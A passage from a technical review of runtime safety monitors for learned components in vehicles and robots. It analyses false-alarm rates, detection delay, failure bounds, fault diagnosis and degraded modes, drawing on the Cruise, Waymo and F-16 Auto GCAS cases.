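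A rule about meaning therefore loses much of what makes temporal logic attractive. It has no natural robustness value, since nobody can measure how far a greeting is from being warm, and its verdict is only as reliable as the model that interprets the text. In *GURU*, Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026) conclude that language models should not automate consequential safety decisions. In their company's system, learned models propose actions, a rule engine checks them against physical limits with explicit units, and a validated physics simulation decides. This division is sensible for spacecraft and reactors, whose main dangers engineers can express in physical quantities, but it would not have saved the backups.

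### Hazards that the rules leave out

All of these methods assume that the written rules cover the hazards, but even the simple braking rule does not. Suppose the car obeys it and brakes at its full 6 m/s² exactly half a second after the gap falls below 40 metres. It then has 30 metres left but needs 33.3 to stop, so it hits the truck at √(400 − 2 × 6 × 30) = 6.3 m/s, or 23 km/h. Braking at only 1 m/s² also satisfies the rule, and the car then hits at 66 km/h. The monitor would correctly report no violation in either case, because the mistake is in the rule.

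A calculation can expose this mistake, but not a hazard that nobody has considered. High compliance figures also reveal little about such hazards. Wang and colleagues report full compliance in eight driving scenarios, but their rules and scenarios came from the same earlier project. When OpenAI's o1 model wrote the rules without seeing examples, the rules prevented violations in only five of the eight scenarios. o1's rules for the household robot caught 71 per cent of the dangerous cases. Similarly, Kamath and colleagues' figure of 100 per cent measures only compliance with the rules their system received.

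How engineers phrase a rule affects how much it covers. The runway system's time limit addresses only one cause of failure, the aircraft's own afternoon shadow, so it would not guard against a hangar's shadow at noon. A rule such as "always be able to stop before the nearest solid surface" specifies an outcome, so it covers overturned trucks, fallen trees and objects that no engineer has thought of. Rules about outcomes seem clearly better when the dangerous outcome can be measured.

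A monitor that checks only for safe distances can miss many road hazards until it is too late. The Waymo cars that entered closed freeway lanes or drove off despite a police officer's hand signals could have done so while keeping a safe distance from every object around them. Engineers can add a rule after such an incident without retraining the network, but the monitor must then recognise a lane closure or a hand signal, which will usually require another learned component.

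## Missed faults, false alarms and delay

Every monitor makes mistakes, whether it examines camera images, activations or written rules. It can miss a dangerous fault, raise an alarm when there is no fault, or raise a correct alarm too late for the fallback to help. Reducing one kind of mistake usually makes another more frequent.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a monitor makes a million decisions, and a dangerous fault is present in 100 of them. It detects 99 per cent of these faults and raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of the other decisions.

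| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous fault | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| No dangerous fault | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |

Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms are real, or about 1 per cent. Better detection would hardly change this, because catching all 100 faults would add only one correct alarm. If π is the share of decisions with a dangerous fault, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

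πd / (πd + (1 − π)f).

For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate f would have to fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 10,000, which is roughly how often the faults occur. Improving the network without improving the monitor reduces the share of alarms that are real. If the network produced only 10 dangerous faults per million decisions, that share would be just 0.1 per cent.

Passengers care about how many false alarms occur per trip. A system that makes ten decisions a second makes 36,000 in an hour's drive, so keeping the chance of any false alarm in that hour below 1 per cent requires a rate per decision below about 1 in 3.6 million. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) also limits the probability of a false alarm over a whole run. It explains that a monitor that compares a system with a model learned from data needs some tolerance, because such a model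 never matches reality exactly and a monitor that checks for any difference will almost certainly find one, even if it is harmless.

The false-alarm rate in operation can also be much higher than the rate the designers aimed for. *RESCUE* (2026) evaluates monitors for robots controlled by vision-language-action models. One monitor's threshold was meant to give a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, but the actual rate was 26.5 per cent on average.

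### Waiting for confirmation

A common remedy is to intervene only after several alarms in a row. If errors in successive frames were independent, the chance of three false alarms in a row would be 0.01³, so a million decisions would produce about one false intervention instead of 9,999. But at ten frames a second, the third alarm comes 0.2 seconds after the first, and a car at 20 m/s travels 4 metres in that time.

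If an odd road sign stays in view, a false alarm might have a 90 per cent chance of recurring in the next frame. With a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent per frame, the probability of three in a row is then 0.01 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81 per cent, so requiring three consecutive alarms removes only about a fifth of the false alarms.

The rule also delays real alarms, especially if the monitor is weak, because a single missed frame resets the count. If the monitor detects a fault in each frame with probability d, independently of the other frames, it needs on average

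(1 − dᵏ) / ((1 − d)dᵏ)

frames to produce k alarms in a row. For three alarms, this is 3.1 frames if d is 99 per cent, but 14 frames if d is 50 per cent, which is close to what Cheng and colleagues' collision predictor achieved on the highway. The car travels 28 metres in 14 frames.

A running score wastes less evidence, because a missed frame lowers the score without resetting it to zero. The theory of quickest detection describes how fast such a monitor can be. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026), which applies the theory to AI agents in finance, gives the general rule that the expected delay grows in proportion to

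ln(1/α) / I.

Here α is the permitted rate of false alarms, and I measures how clearly an average frame during a fault differs from a normal one. For a monitor with only a yes-or-no output, I = d ln(d/f) + (1 − d) ln((1 − d)/(1 − f)). With d at 50 per cent and f at 1 per cent, I is 1.61. For one false alarm per million frames, the delay is roughly 13.8/1.61, or about nine frames instead of 14. Because the delay depends on the logarithm of α, making false alarms a hundred times rarer adds only about three frames, or 6 metres. This calculation also assumes independent frames, so real delays will usually be longer.

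Each 0.1 seconds of delay costs the car 2 metres, but this does no harm if there is room to spare. The laser scanner detects the overturned truck at 80 metres, and the monitor has to take over at 46.5 metres, so it has almost 1.7 seconds to confirm the alarm. A pedestrian who steps out from behind a van 44 metres ahead leaves it almost no time. Once the car has passed the last point at which it could still stop, even a short delay matters. With brakes that slow the car by 6 m/s², the results are:

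| Delay beyond the last safe moment | Distance lost | Impact speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 2 m | 18 km/h |
| 0.2 s | 4 m | 25 km/h |
| 0.5 s | 10 m | 39 km/h |
| 1.0 s | 20 m | 56 km/h |

Designers can also use spare distance to work out how many mistakes a monitor can make. *Technical-Report: Automating Recoverability Proofs for Cyber-Physical Systems with Runtime Assurance Architectures* (2023) sorts a vehicle's situations into levels of risk. At the safest level in its driving example, the monitor can misjudge the risk for two cycles before the vehicle breaks the safe-distance rule. At the next level it can do so for one cycle, and at the most dangerous level it has to be right every time. By the same reasoning, the car can tolerate two wrong checks at 51 metres from the truck, but none at 47 metres. If the monitor checks too rarely, the vehicle may pass through a whole level between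 two checks.

### Measuring the effect on the whole system

Detection accuracy, the share of decisions that are correct, is a poor measure when faults are rare. A monitor that never raises an alarm would miss every fault, yet it would be right 99.99 per cent of the time, compared with 99 per cent for the monitor in the first example.

Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, propose measuring what a monitor does to the whole system. They give each output of the network two scores, one for how safe the vehicle is afterwards and one for how well it progresses with its task. They then compare the vehicle with and without the monitor, and with an imaginary network that is always right:

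- Safety gain is the average safety score with the monitor minus the average without it.
- Residual hazard is the average safety score with the perfect network minus the average with the real network and its monitor.
- Availability cost is the average task score without the monitor minus the average with it.

Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the hazard of the unmonitored network. In the simplest scoring, a missed fault scores 0 for safety, a false alarm scores 0 for the task, and everything else scores 1. The monitor in the first example then has a safety gain of 0.000099, a residual hazard of 0.000001 and an availability cost of 0.009999. The monitor that never raises an alarm has no safety gain or availability cost, and its residual hazard is 0.0001.

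More detailed scoring can reflect how dangerous each error is. Suppose a network misses 100 vehicles, of which 90 are parked off the road and 10 are in the car's lane. A monitor that catches only the 90 parked vehicles detects 90 per cent of the errors but adds almost nothing to safety, while one that catches only the other 10 removes nearly all the danger. Safety gain can be negative, for example if needless emergency braking causes rear-end collisions.

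In practice, engineers cannot calculate every possible consequence of an output, so they estimate the scores from a set of images with known answers. Guerin and colleagues stress that the results apply only to the network and operating conditions evaluated. They also assume that the vehicle would behave perfectly if the network were always right, so their measures leave out planner errors.

The timing of an alarm can matter as much as its accuracy. *RESCUE* estimates whether intervening at the alarm leads to a better result than letting the robot continue. One monitor had only 2.3 per cent false alarms, yet acting on its alarms did more harm than good. When the robot continued without intervention, every real monitor raised its alarm after the last recoverable moment in more than half of the episodes where both times were known. Late alarms were not always due to a poor monitor, because the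 last recoverable moment often came very early.

The same experiments show how a conventional detection score can mislead. All 262 failed attempts ran to the 220-step time limit, so a monitor could score well just by recognising long attempts. A simple monitor that counted the steps since the robot last made progress scored 0.979, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Correcting for attempt length lowered its score to 0.637.

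### A benchmark with fuzzy rules

*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Trapp and Weiss, 2025) uses the three measures to test a monitor made of fuzzy rules, whose conditions can apply partly. The monitor uses the weather, road type, time of day and image qualities such as brightness and contrast to learn when an object detector tends to miss things. One of its ten rules marks the detector as unreliable on city streets on clear nights when visibility is poor. People can read these rules and use them to decide where the car may operate.

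The researchers excluded the two sets of conditions that the rules marked as unreliable, then tested whether the monitor could catch the remaining errors. They counted an error as hazardous if the detector missed a stopped car in the region ahead. The last column below is the safety gain divided by the sum of safety gain and residual hazard.

| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Hazard removed |
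|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random alarms | 0.0015 | 0.0023 | 0.43 | 40% |
| Naive Bayes | 0.0022 | 0.0035 | 0.39 | 38% |
| Decision tree | 0.0011 | 0.0038 | 0.40 | 23% |
| Neural network | 0.0048 | 0.0009 | 0.77 | 85% |
| Fuzzy rules | 0 | 0.0050 | 0.03 | 0% |

Salvi and colleagues' monitor reduced availability by far the least, but it caught none of the hazardous errors. They still conclude that it improves safety without reducing availability much, and they attribute the missed errors to the detector's reliability under the permitted conditions, which left little hazard to remove. Yet the neural network removed most of that hazard, although it needlessly rejected the detector's output on 77 per cent of the images. A monitor that flagged 77 per cent of the images at random would remove about 77 per cent of the hazard, so the neural network did only slightly better than chance. The other monitors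 did no better than chance. General conditions such as weather and brightness may not contain enough information to predict in which images the detector will miss a car.

The benchmark is also very small. With 2,626 validation images, a rate of half a per cent is only about 13 hazardous errors. Safety gain and residual hazard should add up to the same total in every row, because all the monitors check the same detector, but the totals range from 0.0038 to 0.0057. This seems to be partly because the denominator in some rows is all the validation images and in others only the 87 per cent taken under permitted conditions.

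In the driving scenario that Salvi and colleagues use, a single missed detection is not yet dangerous, because a tracking program keeps a record of each detected car and drops it only after nine missed detections in a row. Five more missed detections then lead to a crash. At ten images a second, all fourteen take 1.4 seconds. A monitor that checks only the tracking program's output could detect the fault only when the car disappears from that output, half a second before the crash. The benchmark scores each image separately, so it does not measure whether an alarm would come in time.

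### Bounding the risk of failure

The safety proof for Simplex assumes that the monitor never wrongly leaves the learned controller in charge. Sylvester Kaczmarek's article *A neuromorphic safety monitor for verifiable runtime assurance in stochastic control loops* (2026) drops this assumption. According to Al-Eryani's *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026), Kaczmarek's article treats the monitor as an imperfect sensor whose missed-fault rate, false-alarm rate and delay distribution have been measured. It uses these measurements to derive an upper bound on the probability of failure over a limited period.

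A simpler bound, which is not Kaczmarek's own formula, shows how such quantities combine. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities. Hence

P(failure) ≤ F(m + ℓ + b) + A·r.

F is the expected number of dangerous faults in the period. For each fault, m is the probability that the monitor misses it, ℓ is the probability that the alarm comes too late, and b is the probability that the fallback fails despite a timely alarm. A is the expected number of false alarms, and r is the probability that a needless intervention causes an accident.

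This example assumes 1,000 hours of driving, or 36 million decisions, with ten dangerous faults. It sets m at 1 per cent, and b and r at 0.1 per cent each. Requiring more alarms in a row makes false alarms rarer but late alarms more likely. The table assumes values for ℓ and treats false alarms in successive frames as independent.

| Alarms required in a row | Late alarms (ℓ) | Expected false alarms | Bound on P(failure) |
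|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 360,000 | Above 1, so no use |
| 3 | 2% | 36 | 0.35 |
| 5 | 4% | Almost none | 0.51 |

Requiring three alarms in a row gives the best result here. Requiring five removes the remaining false alarms, but the harm from additional late alarms outweighs that benefit. Even with three, the risk of failure in 1,000 hours is 35 per cent, which is far too high. By comparison, Hobbs and colleagues cite a threshold of one in a billion flight hours for the worst failures in commercial aviation. With three alarms required, about one dangerous fault in 32 still gets past the monitor and the fallback, so the learned controller itself has to be quite reliable.

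The bound holds even if the faults are not independent, but the rates must be correct for the faults that actually occur. If fog impairs both the network and the monitor, a value of m measured in clear weather is too low. If an attacker can choose the monitor's errors, the monitor has no fixed error rate, as Al-Eryani points out.

Measuring m requires examples of faults. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) gives a bound on it for a calibrated monitor:

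P(missed fault) ≤ δ + 1/(n + 1) + TV.

δ is the miss rate that the designers aim for, n is the size of the calibration set, and TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that calibration and operating conditions give to any event. With δ at 5 per cent, 99 calibration examples and no change in conditions, the bound is 6 per cent. If TV is 0.2, it rises to 26 per cent. The conformal methods described earlier limit false alarms, whereas this bound limits missed faults. But nobody can measure TV for conditions that they have not yet encountered.

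The fallback's proof may also be wrong. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) accounts for this with a residual risk η, separate from the checker's risk at each step. If the checker's risk is one in a million per step, the total risk over an hour of 36,000 steps is at most η plus 3.6 per cent, and a perfect checker would remove only the 3.6 per cent.

A monitor's computation can take very little time. Kaczmarek's *Verifiable Control and Calibrated Trust in Embodied Neuromorphic Agents for Safety-Critical Applications* describes a monitor for a lunar rover that checks simple limits on speed, motor current and predicted time to collision. The monitor and the program that overrides unsafe commands together take 0.35 milliseconds in a typical cycle and at most 0.48 milliseconds in 99 per cent of cycles. A car at 20 m/s would travel about a centimetre in 0.48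 milliseconds. Most of the delay in a well-built monitor will therefore come from collecting enough evidence. A rover with a 2-millisecond control cycle would still exceed the 0.48-millisecond figure about five times a second, so it is not a worst case.

### Evidence from the F-16

Auto GCAS, the F-16's ground collision avoidance system, has been in service since autumn 2014. It limits needless interventions by waiting until just before its recovery manoeuvre becomes necessary. A pilot can therefore fly low over flat ground without triggering it, as long as the predicted pull-up clears the terrain.

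In the May 2016 dive, the unconscious student pilot's aircraft lost an average of more than 90 feet of altitude every tenth of a second. Hobbs and colleagues recount that automatic voice warnings of "altitude" and then "pull up" sounded. The instructor, watching from another aircraft, ordered the student to recover at 12,500 feet, again at 11,000 and again at 9,000. The system took over at about the time of the third order. Such warnings let a conscious pilot respond before the system takes over, but this student could not respond.

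This rescue shows that the method can work outside a simulation, but not how reliable it is. Even a full count of saved aircraft and pilots would include only the successes. Estimating the missed-fault rate also requires counting the crashes that the system should have prevented, and estimating the false-alarm rate requires counting unnecessary pull-ups. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the system misses fewer than 1 per cent of emergencies, the Air Force would need about 300 emergencies in a row without a miss. A fighter fleet is unlikely to have that many emergencies in a few years.

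Auto GCAS also has an easier task than a monitor in a driverless car. The terrain is fixed and mapped, whereas a car's monitor has to detect pedestrians and overturned trucks as they appear. Pulling up usually takes an aircraft into empty air, but a car that brakes hard may be hit from behind. Auto GCAS also monitors a trained pilot, who rarely flies towards the ground by mistake, so F in the bound is small. If a learned controller makes dangerous errors a hundred times as often, a monitor with the same miss rate will let through a hundred times as many.

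## Diagnosing the fault and recovering from it

The cause of an alarm is rarely clear from the alarm alone. After the car has braked because the laser scan and the object list do not match, its options depend on what went wrong. If there is mud on the camera lens, for example, it may be able to continue slowly using its other sensors.

### From an alarm to a response

Engineers usually locate a fault by calculating residuals, the differences between measurements and the values they would expect if everything worked. Different faults should leave different patterns of large and small residuals. Suppose the car has a radar as well as the camera network and the scanner. If one of the three is wrong, its output differs from the other two, which match each other. With only two sources, the car can detect a disagreement, but that is not enough to identify which source to exclude. Even with three,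 a majority vote will exclude the correct source if the other two fail in the same way.

This comparison finds the faulty source, but the right response also depends on the kind of fault. Mud on the camera stays in the same place in the image while the scenery moves, which helps to distinguish it from a gap in the training data.

| Fault | Example | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor fault | Mud on the lens | Exclude the sensor and drive no faster than the remaining ones allow |
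| Perception error | A truck missing from the object list | Interpret the data by another method, or slow down until the scene changes |
| Physical damage | Brakes that have lost half their force | Change the controller and recalculate the recoverable set |
| Corrupted software | A crashed planner | Let the fallback drive while the software restarts from a trusted copy |

A vehicle that keeps driving at lower speed or with fewer functions is in a degraded mode. Its limits follow from the earlier braking formula. If the only working sensor has a range of 30 metres, a car that brakes at 6 m/s² after a half-second delay can drive at no more than about 16 m/s, or 58 km/h. When no degraded mode is good enough, the vehicle performs a minimal-risk manoeuvre, which ends the trip with as little danger as possible, for instance by pulling over. It can also call a human for help.

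### An underwater vehicle that checks its own diagnosis

*Fault-Adaptive Autonomy in Systems with Learning-Enabled Components* (Stojcsics, Boursinos and colleagues, 2021) presents such responses, designed at Vanderbilt University for a simulated underwater vehicle. Four thrusters (small motor-driven propellers) move the vehicle horizontally, and two move it vertically. Seaweed or a fishing net can weaken a thruster, which makes the vehicle veer off course. A neural network reads 13 numbers every second: the command to each thruster, each thruster's rotation speed, and the commanded change of heading. It then chooses among 22 diagnoses. One is normal operation, one is a fault in a vertical thruster, and the other 20 each name a horizontal thruster and one of five levels of remaining efficiency.

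The diagnosing network is also a learned component, so a monitor checks its diagnosis before the vehicle acts on it. The monitor uses conformal p-values, as in the detectors described earlier, but computes one for each possible diagnosis. The credibility of the network's diagnosis is its p-value, and the confidence is 1 minus the largest p-value among the alternatives. For example, if the network's diagnosis has a p-value of 0.60 and the runner-up has 0.05, credibility is 0.60 and confidence is 0.95. If the runner-up has 0.55 instead, confidence falls to 0.45 because the two diagnoses fit almost equally well. The monitor accepts the diagnosis if a weighted combination of credibility and confidence passes a threshold.

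The vehicle's response depends on how weak the thruster is. If a horizontal thruster retains 50 to 90 per cent of its efficiency, the vehicle weakens the matching thruster on the other side to travel straight again. For example, a thruster at 63 per cent should be diagnosed as "60 to 70 per cent", and the vehicle then reduces the matching thruster to 65 per cent. Below 50 per cent, the vehicle switches off both thrusters in the pair and continues with half its horizontal thrust. It never rebalances the vertical thrusters, because weakening both could leave it unable to surface. If the alarm for a vertical thruster persists, the vehicle surfaces.

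The researchers simulated 349 five-minute runs to train the network and calibrate the monitor. They then simulated 60 missions, three for each of the twenty horizontal faults, and ran each mission once with rebalancing and once without. These missions had sharper turns than the training runs, and the network's accuracy fell from 93 to 84 per cent. The table, calculated from the published percentages, shows how each check sorts 100 diagnoses.

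| Check on the network | Correct, accepted | Wrong, accepted | Wrong, rejected | Correct, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Network's own softmax probability, at least 99% | 18 | 1 | 15 | 66 |
| Conformal monitor | 83 | 5 | 11 | 1 |

Stojcsics and colleagues describe this as a rise in recall from 84 to 98 per cent. The two figures seem to measure different things, because the second is the share of correct diagnoses that the monitor accepted. A more informative result is that the monitor rejected about two thirds of the wrong diagnoses and hardly any correct ones. The softmax check performs so badly partly because its threshold is very strict. Even with the conformal monitor, the vehicle accepts a wrong diagnosis about every 20 seconds, although an error of one efficiency level may do little harm.

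Rebalancing the thrusters reduced the number of missions the vehicle failed to complete from 27 of 60 to 6. On average, the vehicle rebalanced 2.4 seconds after the fault began. All six remaining failures involved a rear thruster that had dropped to 41 per cent. The network had identified these faults correctly and quickly, but the vehicle could not finish in the allotted time with both rear thrusters off. The average distance from the planned path fell from 5.75 to 1.99 metres, or to 1.63 metres excluding the six failed missions.

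When a diagnosis is rejected, the vehicle carries on as if it were undamaged. This is reasonable for a single rejection, because the next diagnosis arrives a second later. But a kind of damage absent from the training data could lead to one rejection after another, and the vehicle would never respond to it. It would be safer to treat a long series of rejections as an alarm.

The vehicle also uses a learned component to find a pipeline in sonar images. As the images become less like the training data, the vehicle first slows to its minimum speed and then stops estimating the pipeline's position until they resemble it again. If it loses the pipeline for two minutes, it circles and searches. If a sensor fails or the battery runs low, it surfaces. These responses have a fixed order of priority, and the response to a low battery overrides all the others.

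### Slowing or halting an aircraft on the runway

An aircraft on the ground can stop, but stopping on a runway is dangerous if another aircraft is about to land. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes how Collins Aerospace, an aviation supplier, dealt with this problem in a demonstration on Boeing's taxiing system. As in the R2U2 study, a neural network uses a wing-mounted camera to estimate how far the aircraft is from the centreline. Boeing's main requirement was that the aircraft stay within 1.5 metres of the line, according to *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020).

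Three monitors estimate the same distance without a neural network, and a selector continually chooses the one with the smallest expected error:

- The satellite monitor adds up the velocity that the GPS receiver measures. It is usually the first choice.
- The vision monitor finds the painted line with conventional edge detection. The selector uses it if GPS is unavailable or less accurate.
- The inertial monitor adds up measured accelerations. The selector uses it only if the other two are unavailable.

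The order makes sense because errors accumulate at different rates. If the measured sideways velocity is wrong by 0.05 m/s, the position is wrong by 1.5 metres after 30 seconds. An error of only 0.01 m/s² in the measured acceleration produces a position error of ½ × 0.01 × t², which reaches 1.5 metres after about 17 seconds and grows ever faster. The vision monitor's error does not accumulate this way, so the system also uses that monitor's estimate to reset the satellite monitor.

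A contingency manager receives the selected estimate and commands normal speed, slow speed or a halt. It bases its command on the aircraft's current position and where it would stop if it braked. For example, an aircraft rolling at 10 m/s, braking at 1 m/s² and pointing 2 degrees away from the centreline needs 50 metres to stop and drifts 1.7 metres sideways. At 5 m/s, it needs 12.5 metres and drifts 0.4 metres. Slowing down therefore makes a later halt safer and gives the network time to improve its estimate. A fourth monitor checks whether the camera image resembles the training data, which helps determine when the aircraft can return to normal speed.

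Collins Aerospace tested this with deliberately badly trained networks. One had been trained only on morning images and had to steer at 4 p.m., and another had been trained only on afternoon images and had to steer at noon. In both cases the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. Collins's videos of the demonstration show that the mechanism can work, but not how often it would fail. The engineers generated the selector and the contingency manager from formal specifications, with a proof that the programs match the specifications, but the proof does not establish that the monitors' error estimates are right.

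Cofer also asks whether engineers can build monitors and a backup that are easier to verify than the network. They probably can for a runway, because the line is painted and the runway's position is known, but a city street has no such line to compare with.

### Damage that invalidates the fallback

The underwater vehicle could rebalance its thrusters because engineers had prepared a response to each fault. Damage to an aircraft can change its motion in ways that no list covers. It can also invalidate the safety proof for a Simplex fallback, which relies on a model of the undamaged aircraft. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha (2018), in *RSimplex*, therefore add a term for whatever the model leaves out:

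ẋ = Ax + Bu + f(x, t).

Here x is the state, ẋ its rate of change and u the command. A and B describe the known behaviour of the vehicle. The unknown term f is small as long as the vehicle is undamaged, and damage makes it larger. RSimplex handles it in three steps:

1. A monitor compares the actual motion with the motion that the model predicts for the same command, and smooths the difference. The result is an estimate of f. A bad command from the learned controller does not distort this estimate, because the prediction uses that same command.
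2. The fallback takes over if the estimate exceeds the largest value possible without damage, or if the state is about to leave the region that the fallback can handle.
3. The fallback adds a correction that cancels most of the estimated f. Wang and colleagues prove that the damaged vehicle then stays within a distance ε of the path that an ideal, undamaged one would take. Engineers shrink the region in which the learned controller may act by ε, so that this deviation cannot break a safety limit.

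The monitor detected 99.9 per cent of 5,000 simulated failures of an aircraft's pitch control within 0.2 seconds. The proof requires a known upper limit on how far damage can change the motion, and a minimum time between failures. It also assumes that no sensor or actuator fails, so it does not cover a broken thruster.

On a wet road, the car may command braking of 6 m/s² and achieve only 3. The monitor can detect the difference almost as soon as the car brakes, but by then the car may be too close to the truck. The fallback cannot cancel the difference either, because that requires spare control force and the tyres have no more grip.

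### Changing modes and calling a human

Langford's *MoDALAS* uses a goal model to decide what the system should do when a learned component becomes unreliable. A goal model is a tree that divides a general aim into smaller goals until a component can achieve each one. The system evaluates these goals during operation, and a "behaviour oracle" for each learned component assesses whether that component's results can be trusted under the current conditions.

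In the car, the goal "avoid obstacles" might have two branches. The first relies on the camera network at up to 80 km/h, and the second relies on the laser scanner at up to 30 km/h. If the oracle rates the network as unreliable in heavy rain, the first branch fails and the car switches to the second. Engineers can inspect and debate such a tree before the car goes on sale. However, the car may choose the wrong branch if the oracle is wrong, and it has no branch left to use if rain also disables the laser and nobody has added a third.

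Langford distinguishes this kind of resilience, in which a system adapts to disturbances, from robustness, in which it is less sensitive to them.

Authorities can also impose a degraded mode on a whole fleet. In November 2026 California ordered Waymo to stop driving on the state's freeways because of an "imminent hazard". The company linked the stoppage to recent encounters with construction zones on Highway 101, according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026).

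*Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) combines several responses in one design. A "function monitor" compares the objects that different perception networks detect in the area immediately relevant to the car, and excludes any network whose results differ from the majority's. An "anomaly monitor" checks for scenes unlike the training data. If it finds one, the car should switch to a simpler program that groups laser points and fits shapes to them, such as a rectangle for a vehicle or a cylinder for a pedestrian. If the car cannot resolve the problem itself, it transfers control to a remote operator, who can change the driving mode, stop the car, steer it or send someone to the scene. The car resumes control only after the operator confirms that the problem is over.

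Aslam and colleagues tested the two monitors separately on a Volkswagen in a car park. In one test they put a picture of a car on a box. The camera network classified it as a truck and the laser network found no vehicle, so the car made an emergency stop. With only two networks there was no majority, so the monitor could detect the disagreement but not identify which network was wrong. In the other test a person lay on the road, and the anomaly monitor raised an alarm and the car stopped. After the researchers retrained the network on the recorded scene, the lying person no longer triggered an alarm. This shows that the network had learned that scene, but not that it would recognise people lying in other positions. The researchers did not test the switch to the simpler program, so the experiments demonstrated only the emergency stop.

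Handing control to a remote operator cannot replace such a stop. If the operator takes five seconds to understand the situation, a car at 20 m/s travels 100 metres, so the car has to reach a stable state by itself first.

### When stopping or pulling over is dangerous

Simplex assumes that the fallback can keep the vehicle safe indefinitely, which for a car usually means standing still, preferably at the roadside. Two incidents in San Francisco show how this assumption can fail.

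On 2 October 2023 a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi braked hard but still hit her. It stopped, then tried to pull over, dragging her along. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) attributes the dragging to the software that detects collisions and chooses the response. Depending on the type of collision, the taxi would either pull over or stay where it was. The software misclassified this collision as one from the side, so the taxi tried to pull over.

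The engineering firm Exponent found that the taxi moved about 20 feet (6 metres) at 7.7 miles per hour, as reported in Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*. One camera showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout, but the software detected her legs only briefly and did not classify or track her. It also failed to recognise that the taxi was already in the lane next to the kerb, where pulling over would have achieved little even if the collision had been from the side.

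The taxi detected the collision, but its diagnosis was wrong and the response depended on it. A safer rule would take the uncertainty into account. Let p be the probability that a person is under the car, H the harm from moving in that case, and h the harm from blocking the lane if nobody is there. Pulling over does less expected harm only if

pH < (1 − p)h.

If H is a thousand times h, p has to be below about 0.1 per cent. A car that has just hit a pedestrian and can no longer locate her has far too little evidence to put p that low.

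Cruise estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 to 100 million miles because of this defect. If the 950 systems in the recall had each driven 100 miles a day, they would have covered 10 million miles, the low end of that range, in three and a half months. Cruise updated the software and reported that the new version would have kept the taxi stationary in this case.

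Staying put can also cause harm. On 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation cut off power to about 30 per cent of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo explained in Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but occasionally ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to proceed. The cars handled 7,000 dark signals successfully, but some stopped and blocked traffic. The power cut had also disabled mobile networks, and Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) points to the danger of cars losing contact with the staff who are supposed to help them.

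Waymo told California's regulator that 829 of its vehicles operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) reports over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that figure is probably a count of stops rather than cars. People had to retrieve vehicles manually in at least 63 cases. At least three vehicles directly hindered emergency services, and an ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes. The city's transport agency, SFMTA, cautions that municipal records cannot fully show the effect on emergency response.

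A remote operator can usually help a single car stopped at a junction within minutes, but a power cut affects hundreds of cars at once, so their requests for help arrive together. Suppose 800 cars each need a confirmation every 20 minutes, which makes 40 requests a minute. If each request takes 30 seconds, 20 operators can keep up. If poor connections double that time, even 30 operators can answer only 30 requests a minute, and the queue grows by ten cars a minute. Each waiting car may be blocking a traffic lane, so the cars need a rule for what to do when no answer arrives, such as turning into a side street while their sensors still work.

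The problem continued in 2026. After Waymo vehicles contributed to gridlock during the Fourth of July celebrations, San Francisco's mayor called for statewide standards for driverless vehicles during major events and emergencies (ABC7 San Francisco, *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown*, 2026). In November, several Waymo cars could not get through flooded streets during a storm and caused traffic jams (Campbell, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 2026). Waymo had recalled vehicles earlier in the year because they might drive through flooded roads. Stopping avoids that danger, but the car still has to stop somewhere that leaves the road clear for an ambulance.

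## Keeping the monitor independent of what it monitors

A single fault inside a car may disable both the learned component and the monitor meant to catch its failures, just as the San Francisco power cut hit the traffic lights and the mobile networks together. Engineers call this a common-cause fault, and adding extra copies of a component does not prevent it. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, mention an aircraft that crashed because one vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system.

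Running a monitor as a separate program in parallel with a network is not enough to make it independent, because a failure in anything they both rely on can affect both.

| What they share | How both can fail | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Processor and memory | A runaway planner uses up the computing time or overwrites the monitor's data | Partitioning |
| Power supply and clock | Both stop, or both misjudge how old their data are | Separate supply and clock |
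| Operating system | It crashes, or an intruder takes it over | Protected execution or separate hardware |
| Sensor | Mud covers the camera | A sensor based on a different physical principle |
| Training data | The data contain no overturned trucks | Different data, or a check without learning |
| Design team | The same people overlook the same hazard | Different people and algorithms |

Partitioning divides one computer into areas that cannot disturb each other. Memory protection stops a program from writing outside its own area, and a fixed timetable reserves time slots for the monitor. A planner that malfunctions therefore cannot disrupt the monitor, but a power supply failure still shuts down every partition. Protected execution shields a program's memory even from the operating system, so an intruder who controls the operating system cannot alter the monitor. The intruder may still be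 able to stop it from running, because the operating system usually decides when each program runs. A second computer with its own power supply avoids most of these problems but adds weight, cost and energy use.

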